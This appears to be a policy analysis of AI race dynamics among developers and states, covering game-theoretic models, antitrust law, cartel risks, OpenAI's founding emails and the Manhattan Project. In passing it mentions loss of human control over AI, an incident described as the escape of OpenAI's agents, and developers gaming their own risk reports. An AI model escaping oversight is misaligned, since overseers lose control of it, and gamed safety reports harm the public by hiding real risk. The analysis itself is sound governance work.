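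Disclosure could weaken deterrence if it showed that a state was just short of the red line, because a rival might act while it still could. It could also do harm if a state revealed only reassuring facts and its rivals later discovered the rest. Company publications, such as the training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic released, may have unintended effects because foreign governments can read them too. A record of rapid acceleration might make a competing company more willing to discuss limits but make a foreign government think that a bid had begun. There is no public evidence that any government has reacted this way.

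### How racing changes a rival's incentives

Many advocates of racing argue that their country must build AGI first because its rivals will try to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this argument even on grounds of national self-interest. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps. The last column below shows how much confidence in its rival a state would need for holding back to be the better choice.

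| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 1/3 |

The dangers of a race include war, misuse and loss of control over AI. A race also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that safety tests are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when it finds a problem. They also doubt that a small lead would allow one country to dominate, since its rivals could steal or copy its models.

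Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, not the exact numbers. Even so, a state never does worse by racing until the final step. The conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being worth more than winning alone, which is harder to establish than the dangers of a race.

They also argue that racing changes the opponent's perceived incentives. A state that races may convince its rival that racing is the only protection against domination and that the two sides could never agree to hold back. The rival then races too, which makes the original prediction self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think that states were racing to AGI in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers moved between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

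*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Matthew Rendall co-wrote, still held in October 2026 that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, better information about China's intentions could remove one American reason to race. Reassuring China would be harder, because American companies are plainly competing to advance, and a Chinese official who sees them speeding up may not care whether the US government told them to.

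Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about deterrence. It could give researchers more time to make AI safe, and it could complement cooperation. But it could create enough hostility to end cooperation, and encourage states to build AI systems designed to overpower an enemy.

### When a pause serves self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the possibility of catastrophe takes the place of a rival's threat. Two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Their decisions depend on four things:

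- the capability gap between them
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, where a safe victory is worth 1 and the cost may be much greater
- technological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build

If losing control would do enough harm, both states pause whatever they expect of each other. If the harm would be small enough, both race. Between these extremes, they may be in an assurance game, where each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, or the leader may pause while the follower sees a chance to overtake it.

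A simplified version of the model shows why uncertainty matters. In it, two equally capable states compete in a winner-takes-all contest, only the winner's carelessness can cause a catastrophe, and each state's chance of winning follows the formula used by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Decisiveness falls as technological uncertainty grows.

| Decisiveness | Both race if losing control costs | Trust matters if it costs | Both pause if it costs |
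|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Less than 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | More than 8.9 |
| 5 | Less than 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.2 | More than 2.2 |

At a decisiveness of 10, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. At a decisiveness of 5, its chance rises only to 68%, so a smaller danger is enough to deter it from racing. The full model gives a similar result. Moderate uncertainty and a smaller advantage for the winner each make a pause rational in more cases.

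States may therefore find it harder to pause as they become more confident that superintelligence is possible, unless they also come to fear it more. The researchers think this fear is growing, citing expert warnings and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But voters do not decide what a government believes about its rivals, and rapid progress in AI probably increases confidence as well as fear.

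In this model, safety information could do more than a promise. Convincing evidence about an accident such as the escape of OpenAI's agents might raise both states' estimates of the harm from losing control. Trust could then be enough to prevent a race where it previously made no difference, or it could become unnecessary. Evidence that superintelligence was close and achievable could have the opposite effect.

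### Penalties for companies

Companies cannot lawfully sabotage one another, but if a rival breaks away, they can punish it by speeding up themselves. Fudenberg and Koh found that this threat can sometimes keep two companies to a safe pace. But carrying out the punishment makes the race more dangerous. A court or regulator could penalize one company without making the others less careful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss this kind of enforcement mainly between states. If breaking an agreement leaves a developer worse off than keeping it, careful developers gain a competitive advantage. They mention severe economic sanctions as a possible penalty but found few concrete proposals for enforcing agreements on AGI. For companies, the equivalent could be liability for harm, fines, or the loss of a license to train or sell powerful models. In May 2023, Altman proposed a similar licensing system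 to the United States Senate, with an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most capable AI systems.

The size of a penalty matters less than the amount a company expects to pay, given its chance of being caught. If a company would earn $2 billion by skipping its tests and releasing a model two months early, and has a 10% chance of being caught, a fine must exceed $20 billion to deter it. Liability is also limited by what a company owns, so once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt the company, a worse one adds nothing to what it pays. A regulator could revoke a license before anyone was hurt, but the company might doubt that a government that depended on its models would do so. The regulator might also have no power over developers abroad, in which case its penalties would not meet Amodei's condition that Chinese companies must slow down too.

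A mistaken penalty is much less dangerous than mistaken sabotage because a company can appeal the penalty in court. Penalties that apply to every developer can also reassure them about each other. If a developer knows its competitors would lose their licenses for skipping tests, it has a reason to expect them to run the tests, even if it distrusts their promises.

But the threat of penalties may make companies share less information with one another, which already worries the Frontier Model Forum. A regulator could reduce this problem by punishing careless releases while protecting companies that promptly report their own mistakes.

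## The case that exchange among companies is too weak, or is collusion

Some critics expect talks among AI companies to change nothing as long as moving fast is profitable, and most of these critics want governments to set legal limits. Others fear that the talks will work, and that the companies will use them to protect themselves from competition.

### Talk without enforcement

Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, believes Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI. But he thinks this concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Anthropic has not delayed its plans to sell shares to the public.

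Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. He expects evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Karpf also thinks an evaluator who has the same skills as the employee at the next desk but earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job at the company.

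Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, has similar doubts about safety tests. The major developers already test their models before release, but he is not convinced that the tests have "teeth", meaning that a bad result would stop anything. He also thinks a company could game its own risk reports. By his account, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another "for real". That example counts against weak laws as much as against voluntary promises. Mowshowitz wants federal legislation that states can strengthen, with companies remaining liable for harm.

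Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he has proposed principles for a federal law. But he thinks voluntary exchange can start to slow the race before a law passes, whereas Karpf fears it will let the industry shape the rules that eventually bind it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to making restraint conditional on what rivals do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) discusses Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve future models. If six more generations pass before people lose control of AI, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the promise would add up to 84 days of delay. Amodei would prefer to wait 60 to 90 days per generation, or 12 to 18 months over six generations, but he will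 not do so without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. If he is right, developers don't need to know one another's intentions before they stop.

Amodei says Anthropic will wait two weeks by itself but would wait two or three months if its rivals did too. The difference also suggests how much rivals' intentions matter to Anthropic, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that only profit affects the company's pace. But Amodei asked for guarantees, which companies cannot provide through conversation alone.

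Competition sometimes rewards care as well. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He has found that after a few candidates do this, those companies usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but notes that candidates may name a practice just to please Anthropic. He also argues that Anthropic's racing to stay influential encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices.

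### Companies outside the room

Suppose a group of developers is six months ahead of a company outside it, and both are progressing at the same rate. If the group stops, the outsider catches up in six months. If the group halves its speed, the outsider needs a year. To hold back for longer without losing their lead, the members must bring the outsider into the group or slow it down some other way, such as through the export controls that Amodei wants to keep. The problem is smaller if the outsider has kept up partly by distilling the group's models, because it would then have less to copy when the group slowed down.

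Chinese companies are the outsiders that American developers mention most, but developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a further difficulty. Such a developer can promise not to release its next model, but it cannot recall a model it has already released, and talks cannot include everyone who has downloaded it. Talks with these developers therefore have to influence them before they release a model.

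A company can also belong to the group without wanting to coordinate. Meta is a member of the Frontier Model Forum, and its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but Zuckerberg opposes joint safety standards, so rivals can infer little from that signature about what Meta will do. If they describe their release plans to a member that has promised nothing, they may only help it time a release to overtake them. They could share more freely in a smaller group of willing companies, but market leaders discussing release plans in private looks a lot like a cartel.

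### How shared plans can hold a cartel together

Members of a cartel agree to limit competition, usually by keeping prices high or output low. Each member can gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so the cartel lasts only if the others would soon notice. Suppose two companies each earn 4 a month while both hold back. If one breaks the agreement, it earns 6 a month until the other finds out. Both then compete at full speed and earn 2 a month each for the rest of the year.

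| Months before the other company notices | Gain before discovery | Loss after discovery | Net result over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 22 | −20 |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 18 | 6 | +12 |

If the companies regularly tell each other their training plans and release dates, they will notice sooner when one of them breaks away, which makes breaking away less attractive. They also learn what counts as a departure. A competitor can infer little from a March release if it didn't know what to expect, but the same release is a clear warning if the company had said June. The effect is the same whether the companies are holding back to run safety tests or to keep profits high.

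Shared information may weaken competition even when rivals don't talk to each other. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case*, studied the Danish market for ready-mixed concrete. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual companies actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions, hoping to make the companies compete harder. Instead, average prices for those grades rose by 15–20% within a year. The economists found that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase. They concluded that publication had probably reduced competition, because a company could no longer offer a customer a discount without its rivals finding out.

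Collusion is much easier over concrete than over AI. One company's concrete is nearly the same as another's, so comparing prices is enough to show who is undercutting whom. AI models differ in many ways and change every few months, so a developer could keep to an agreed release date while competing harder on everything else. The Danish figures also concern prices, which frontier developers have no evident reason to discuss in safety talks. But the case is a warning about public disclosure, because the companies did not need to meet privately to benefit from the published figures.

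Information alone seems to have made the Danish companies compete less, without any promise or penalty, which also weakens the claim that exchange never changes what companies do. But those companies all gained from higher prices, whereas a developer that slows down for safety may lose money even if everyone else slows down too. Exchange could therefore support higher prices without being enough to produce careful testing.

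A joint slowdown might also be profitable without making anyone safer. Suppose several developers each spend $10 billion on a new generation of models every six months. If they all agreed to do so once a year instead, each would save $10 billion a year without fear of losing customers to the others. The agreement would not require them to spend the extra six months on safety.

### Who benefits from safety rules

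Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, thinks the largest companies are using safety to protect their position. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him objecting to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, said that in his personal opinion, companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

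Fixed costs make the charge plausible. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on compliance, while a company with $200 million spends 25%. But limits on the most capable models would bind the leaders first and give smaller companies time to catch up, so they would be a poor way to protect incumbents. The effect on competition depends on whether the rules apply to every developer or only to those at the frontier.

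Gomez has commercial interests too, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticizes. A proposal that benefits its author can still be right. Karpf, for example, thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic but calls them potentially good ideas.

Meta prefers to leave each company responsible for its own products, an approach that avoids most of these objections. But it does not help a developer that would run longer tests only if it knew that others would too.

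### What American law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate it, even if a rival later makes the same decision. But courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, which could include private messages about future plans followed by matching delays.

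Holland & Knight explains that some agreements between competitors, including price-fixing and "naked" restrictions on output, are illegal "per se", which means a court does not ask whether they did any good. Courts judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A joint promise by developers to slow down could be illegal per se. A court is much more likely to apply the rule of reason if developers invest jointly in safety research and each sets its own schedule.

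An agreement to restrict output may violate antitrust law even if its motives are good. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. A developer would be making a similar argument if it defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI unsafe.

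Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* separates subjects that resemble ordinary cybersecurity work from those closer to business strategy. The table combines that distinction with Holland & Knight's analysis.

| What developers exchange or agree | Likely legal position | Use in calming a race |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, misuse, incidents, protective methods | Low risk if the exchange is narrow and technical | Improves safeguards but reveals little about plans |
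| Joint safety tests and research | Probably lawful under the rule of reason | Shows how carefully a rival works |
| Capabilities, training investment, technical standards | Closer to the line | Corrects beliefs about progress |
| Release dates and conditions for deployment | Closer to the line, especially if rivals then act alike | Shows what a rival intends |
| An agreement to slow training or delay release | May be illegal per se | Could restrain every member |

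The more useful information is for reassuring rivals, the greater the legal risk of sharing it. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer's public statement that it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. Its rivals need this information, but an antitrust lawyer could read the statement as an invitation to restrict output.

Companies also have less official guidance than before. In 2000, the FTC and the Department of Justice, the other federal enforcer, issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. They had already withdrawn health care statements in which they promised not to challenge certain kinds of information-sharing, according to DLA Piper (2026). In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and Ferguson complained that the withdrawal had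 left millions of businesses without guidance. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries in their response. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* notes that they also singled out information-sharing as an area to watch.

In a 2014 joint statement, the FTC and the Department of Justice told companies that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement probably still helps with much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members share, but it doesn't settle whether they can discuss release dates or the pace of development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research ventures some protection by requiring courts to judge them under the rule of reason and by limiting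 damages to actual rather than triple damages for ventures that notify the government.

Companies with a specific plan can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the department has revived the practice. Such a letter would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, although a court might give it some weight. The four subscribers who sued the developers in September could therefore have done so even if the department had said it did not intend to challenge the talks.

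### How European rules differ

Under Article 101 of the European Union's main competition treaty, companies can break the law by exchanging sensitive information even if they never agree on what to do with it. A single meeting can be enough, and authorities presume that a company that stays in the market uses what it heard. But the treaty allows some restrictions on competition that improve products or technology. The companies must prove that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains.

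A joint AI slowdown might not pass that test, particularly if most of the people it protected were not customers. European authorities have already punished companies for holding back technology together. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. That agreement made the cars worse for public health. AI developers would argue that theirs made AI safer, but they would need evidence for that claim.

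### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked in September 2026 for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Lehane of OpenAI saw no need for one, and Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he cited airlines as competitors that help one another with safety. The two disagree less than this suggests, because Lehane was defending talks about safety, most of which antitrust law probably allows. Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, and coordinating those limits carries much more legal risk.

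Most current and former enforcers took Lehane's side. Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it. His current successor, Stanley Woodward, was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but said in mid-September that none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by early October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

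In April, before Amodei's essay appeared, the department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, would not comment specifically on the companies' exchanges about distillation but said the department monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the major developers had already shown that they were not motivated by safety. This expert preferred regulation in advance, which is close to Karpf's position.

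Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation. The enforcers' assurances reduce that danger for technical exchanges. They are less helpful to a company that wants to discuss the pace of development, because officials have said that safety cooperation is lawful but not whether a joint delay would qualify.

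### What the Banks–Schiff bill would permit

Seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that could settle part of this uncertainty. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presented the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage that would let companies share information about threats. Google supported the bill. NDTV Profit also described it as a bill about threats, but the bill's text covers the pace of development as well.

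The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance about listed security risks, including theft by China, help with making weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over AI. The second would let them coordinate or agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI in order to reduce those risks. One of the listed risks is AI that improves other AI on its own in a way that makes the other risks more likely. Several developers could therefore plausibly use the second exemption to adopt the 60-day waiting period that Amodei wants.

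The companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division before the delay began, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need permission. The government would keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why new models had stopped arriving. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of the action, if any, served another purpose. That could be difficult, because Amodei has argued that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, and a plaintiff could quote this as evidence of a commercial motive.

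Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar text in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would protect exchanges of information meant to coordinate a delay, but it does not expressly mention agreements to delay. It would require notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department, and either agency could remove the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith. The Senate version gives the FTC no role, which matters because the FTC's chairman is openly suspicious of exemptions.

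*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether the exemption survived the later negotiations.

If it became law, the bill would cover pace, but it would cover intentions only indirectly. Companies negotiating a joint delay could presumably tell one another what they would do if the others held back, since they can hardly coordinate otherwise. A developer that wanted to know a rival's release date without negotiating a delay would have to rely on the first exemption. It would need to show that the date related to a listed risk, that it used the date only for security, and that it had reasonable controls to prevent other uses. Such controls are harder to apply to a release date than to a list of jailbreaks, which can stay with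 the security team, because a chief executive who knows a rival's date cannot easily ignore it when setting their own.

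## Whether racing rests on mistaken beliefs or on real incentives

Sharing information can correct developers' mistaken beliefs about their rivals, but it doesn't remove their desire to win. How much it can reduce racing therefore depends on whether developers race because of those beliefs or because they want to win.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that a company's reason for racing can change as development becomes more dangerous. While the danger is small compared with the profit from further development, the company keeps going whatever its rival does. Once the danger is large enough, it wants to stop if its rival stops, but not otherwise. Hassabis and Amodei both placed themselves in the second situation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too.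 Amodei said he would prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Mistaken beliefs matter most in the second situation. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company suspects its rival will never stop racing. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even if both would have been willing to stop. If it is weaker, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and when trust is high, two companies that are both willing to stop will rarely race forever. Showing each company what the other was really like could prevent the disaster in this situation, but it would not in the first.

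### What OpenAI's founders feared

Some of the best evidence of what one developer believed about another comes from private messages between OpenAI's founders, which Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company put on record. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before.

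OpenAI's founders feared that DeepMind was far ahead. In February 2016 Musk estimated that DeepMind had probably more than a 10% chance of building a "deep mind" within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied the same day that nobody could build such a system yet because key ideas were missing. Sutskever was right that it would take longer, but this doesn't refute Musk's estimate, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

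Musk's later forecast proved less accurate. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a January 2018 email in which Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Less than five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google had to catch up. But Musk was describing OpenAI's path as an underfunded nonprofit, which it left in 2019 by creating a for-profit arm. The fear of losing to Google may have helped prompt that change, and so helped make the forecast false.

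The founders also feared what DeepMind would do if it won. Musk wrote of its "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" in 2015, and a few months later said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". According to Digitpatrox, Greg Brockman, another founder, testified that the first question he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they shared his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

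The published messages offer little support for this, since they include no plan or statement from DeepMind to that effect, only the founders' descriptions of its philosophy. Musk did have one first-hand reason to distrust Google. Fortune (2026) reports his testimony that Google's co-founder Larry Page had once called him a "specieist", an insult he blamed for the whole story of OpenAI. If Musk remembered the conversation correctly, he and Page disagreed about how much human survival matters. More dialogue might only have confirmed that real difference in values, but it isn't evidence of what Hassabis wanted. Hassabis's support for a joint pause in 2026 is weak evidence against the founders' fear, because he gave it a decade later and sacrificed nothing by doing so. Nobody has shown whether the founders were right about DeepMind's intentions.

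PC Gamer asks whether they distrusted Hassabis himself or just did not want Google to control AGI. Proof of Hassabis's good character would have answered only the first objection, because Google owned DeepMind and could have replaced him.

Brockman and Sutskever came to have the same worry about Musk. In the email about dictatorship, they objected to a company structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose. Musk had said he did not want to control AGI, but his conduct in the negotiations convinced them otherwise. In the same email, they told Altman that they did not understand his "cost function" or why he cared so much about being chief executive. The four men had worked together for almost two years, shared their plans and written to one another constantly, yet they could not agree on what each of them wanted. Occasional meetings between competing companies are unlikely to do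 better. Part of the trouble was that the four were bargaining over power, which gave each a reason to doubt what the others said, but competing developers have such reasons too.

Musk also followed a rule that would have weakened the effect of most reassurance. He wrote in February 2016 that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This can be a sensible rule. Suppose a company suffers 1 unit of harm if it hurries when its rival is far behind, and 9 units if it fails to hurry when its rival is close. It does better to hurry whenever it thinks the rival is more than 10% likely to be close. If the rival is actually far behind, news that lowers the company's estimate from 50% to 20% corrects most of its error, but the company still hurries.

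The founders acted on their fears. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman had "just got word" that DeepMind would try to kill it with huge counteroffers to its staff, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 the next day. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. Rivals who judged OpenAI by that announcement would have relied on a figure chosen to impress. The founders' fear led them to create another competitor, but there is no sign in these early messages that they cut back on safety, which Altman had called a "first-class requirement".

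### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

American scientists began work on an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive Development of Dangerous Technologies*, uses the American and German programs to introduce races in which the winner gains a decisive advantage. But Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. In November 1944, the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German program was years behind.

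The Manhattan Project did not slow down even after thorough evidence corrected the mistaken belief that Germany was still trying to build a bomb. Its scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined only to deter a German bomb, was almost alone in leaving over this. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up.

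In a 1985 essay on his departure, Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. By then, those involved had reasons to continue that did not depend on Germany.

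The project's attitude to danger did not change much either. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of their study of technology races, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) write that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations. The calculations showed ignition was very unlikely, but Teller and his colleagues worried until the test was over. Emery, Park and Trager think uncertainty about Germany's progress partly explains why the project put speed before safety. They also cite the former defense analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany had plainly lost.

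The case is strong evidence that a race begun by mistake can continue after the mistake is corrected. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, since the United States was still at war with Japan and could give the bomb a new purpose at once. If Americans had learned in 1942, before they built the factories, what they learned in 1944, they might have made the project smaller or slower. Today's AI developers already have data centers and customers, so their position is closer to that of the Americans in 1944. The United States later also misjudged the number of Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union really was building them.

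### Racing without a mistake

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show how companies can race without misjudging one another. Each company in their model divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

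A simplified version shows why. Each company's chance of winning is its share of the companies' total spending on speed. If it wins, the chance that its AI works equals the fraction of its resources that it spends on safety. It earns 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 otherwise. All the companies have equal resources and correctly predict one another's choices.

| Number of companies | Share of resources each spends on speed | Chance of disaster |
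|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 44% | 44% |
| 10 | 47% | 47% |

With one equal rival, a company that spends 1% more on speed raises its chance of winning by about 0.5% in relative terms. With nine rivals, the same increase raises it by 0.9%, because the company takes almost all of the gain from others. The proportional gain from speed therefore grows with the number of rivals, while the loss of safety stays the same.

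Companies may race even when they expect AGI to harm them. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every company 150, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Winning is then worth −25 on average, but letting a rival win is worth −75, because the losers share the catastrophe but not the benefit. Every company would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it than let a rival do so. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find a critical number of companies above which this happens. UChicago Harris (2026), an article from the school where two of them work, suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It also quotes Bueno de Mesquita's view that companies may support industry-wide rules simply because common limits would relieve the pressure on them. A rival that calls for restraint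 may therefore be sincere and still intend to race until the rules are in place.

The policy results follow from the same mechanism. Mergers can reduce the danger by leaving fewer competitors. Giving each company more computing power or money always brings AGI sooner, but when the number of companies is below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer, because companies put part of the extra resources into safety. Above that number, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. A cautious government project can help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private competitors to be more careful. A company can also help by convincingly committing to a slower, safer approach, since its rivals then slow down too.

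The stripped-down version can be used to compare what different kinds of information would do:

- **Correcting a mistake about a rival.** With two companies, one that wrongly believes its rival spends 50% on speed will spend 37% itself. Learning the truth brings it down to 33%, so most of the racing remains.
- **A commitment the rival can verify.** If one company proves that it will spend only 28% on speed, the other cuts its own share from 33% to 32%. Both gain slightly.
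- **Evidence that a disaster would be worse than expected.** If companies had ignored the harm a disaster would do them, and learn that it would cost each of them as much as a safe victory is worth, two companies cut their speed spending from 33% to 20%, and five cut it from 44% to 29%.

Safety information helps most here, and information about a rival's intentions helps little. This ranking depends on the developers' incentives. In an assurance game, where each developer prefers to hold back if the others do, correcting one mistaken belief about a rival's intentions can end the race.

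Theorists disagree about how the number of competitors affects a race. Polborn found in his own earlier paper that additional competitors make a race less reckless, and that the most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can last. If so, learning about that competitor would matter far more than learning about the others. In both papers, however, two well-informed competitors are enough to create the danger.

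### How much of the race the prize explains

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative model to compare three developers racing with the same three following a common rule. In the model, the last stage before AI surpasses human scientists takes 18 months when they race and 69 months under the rule. Gan argues that they move faster when racing because each developer gains commercially from arriving first and bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

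When the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the commercial contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. When that risk is 25%, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap. The contest appears to account for less of the gap if the other cause is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65% when the risk is 75% and 44% when the risk is 25%.

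These figures do not show that real developers race for the prize rather than out of mistaken fear. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then works out how strong an incentive would make that choice worthwhile. Impatience and the shared danger account for less than a tenth of that incentive, so Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level supplies the rest. If real developers were racing partly because they overestimated their rivals, this method would attribute that part of their racing to the prize.

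Gan finds one kind of exchange that would change the incentives. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But they would have to give away their technology as well as report their progress. Gan adds that companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. In this model, the White House accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

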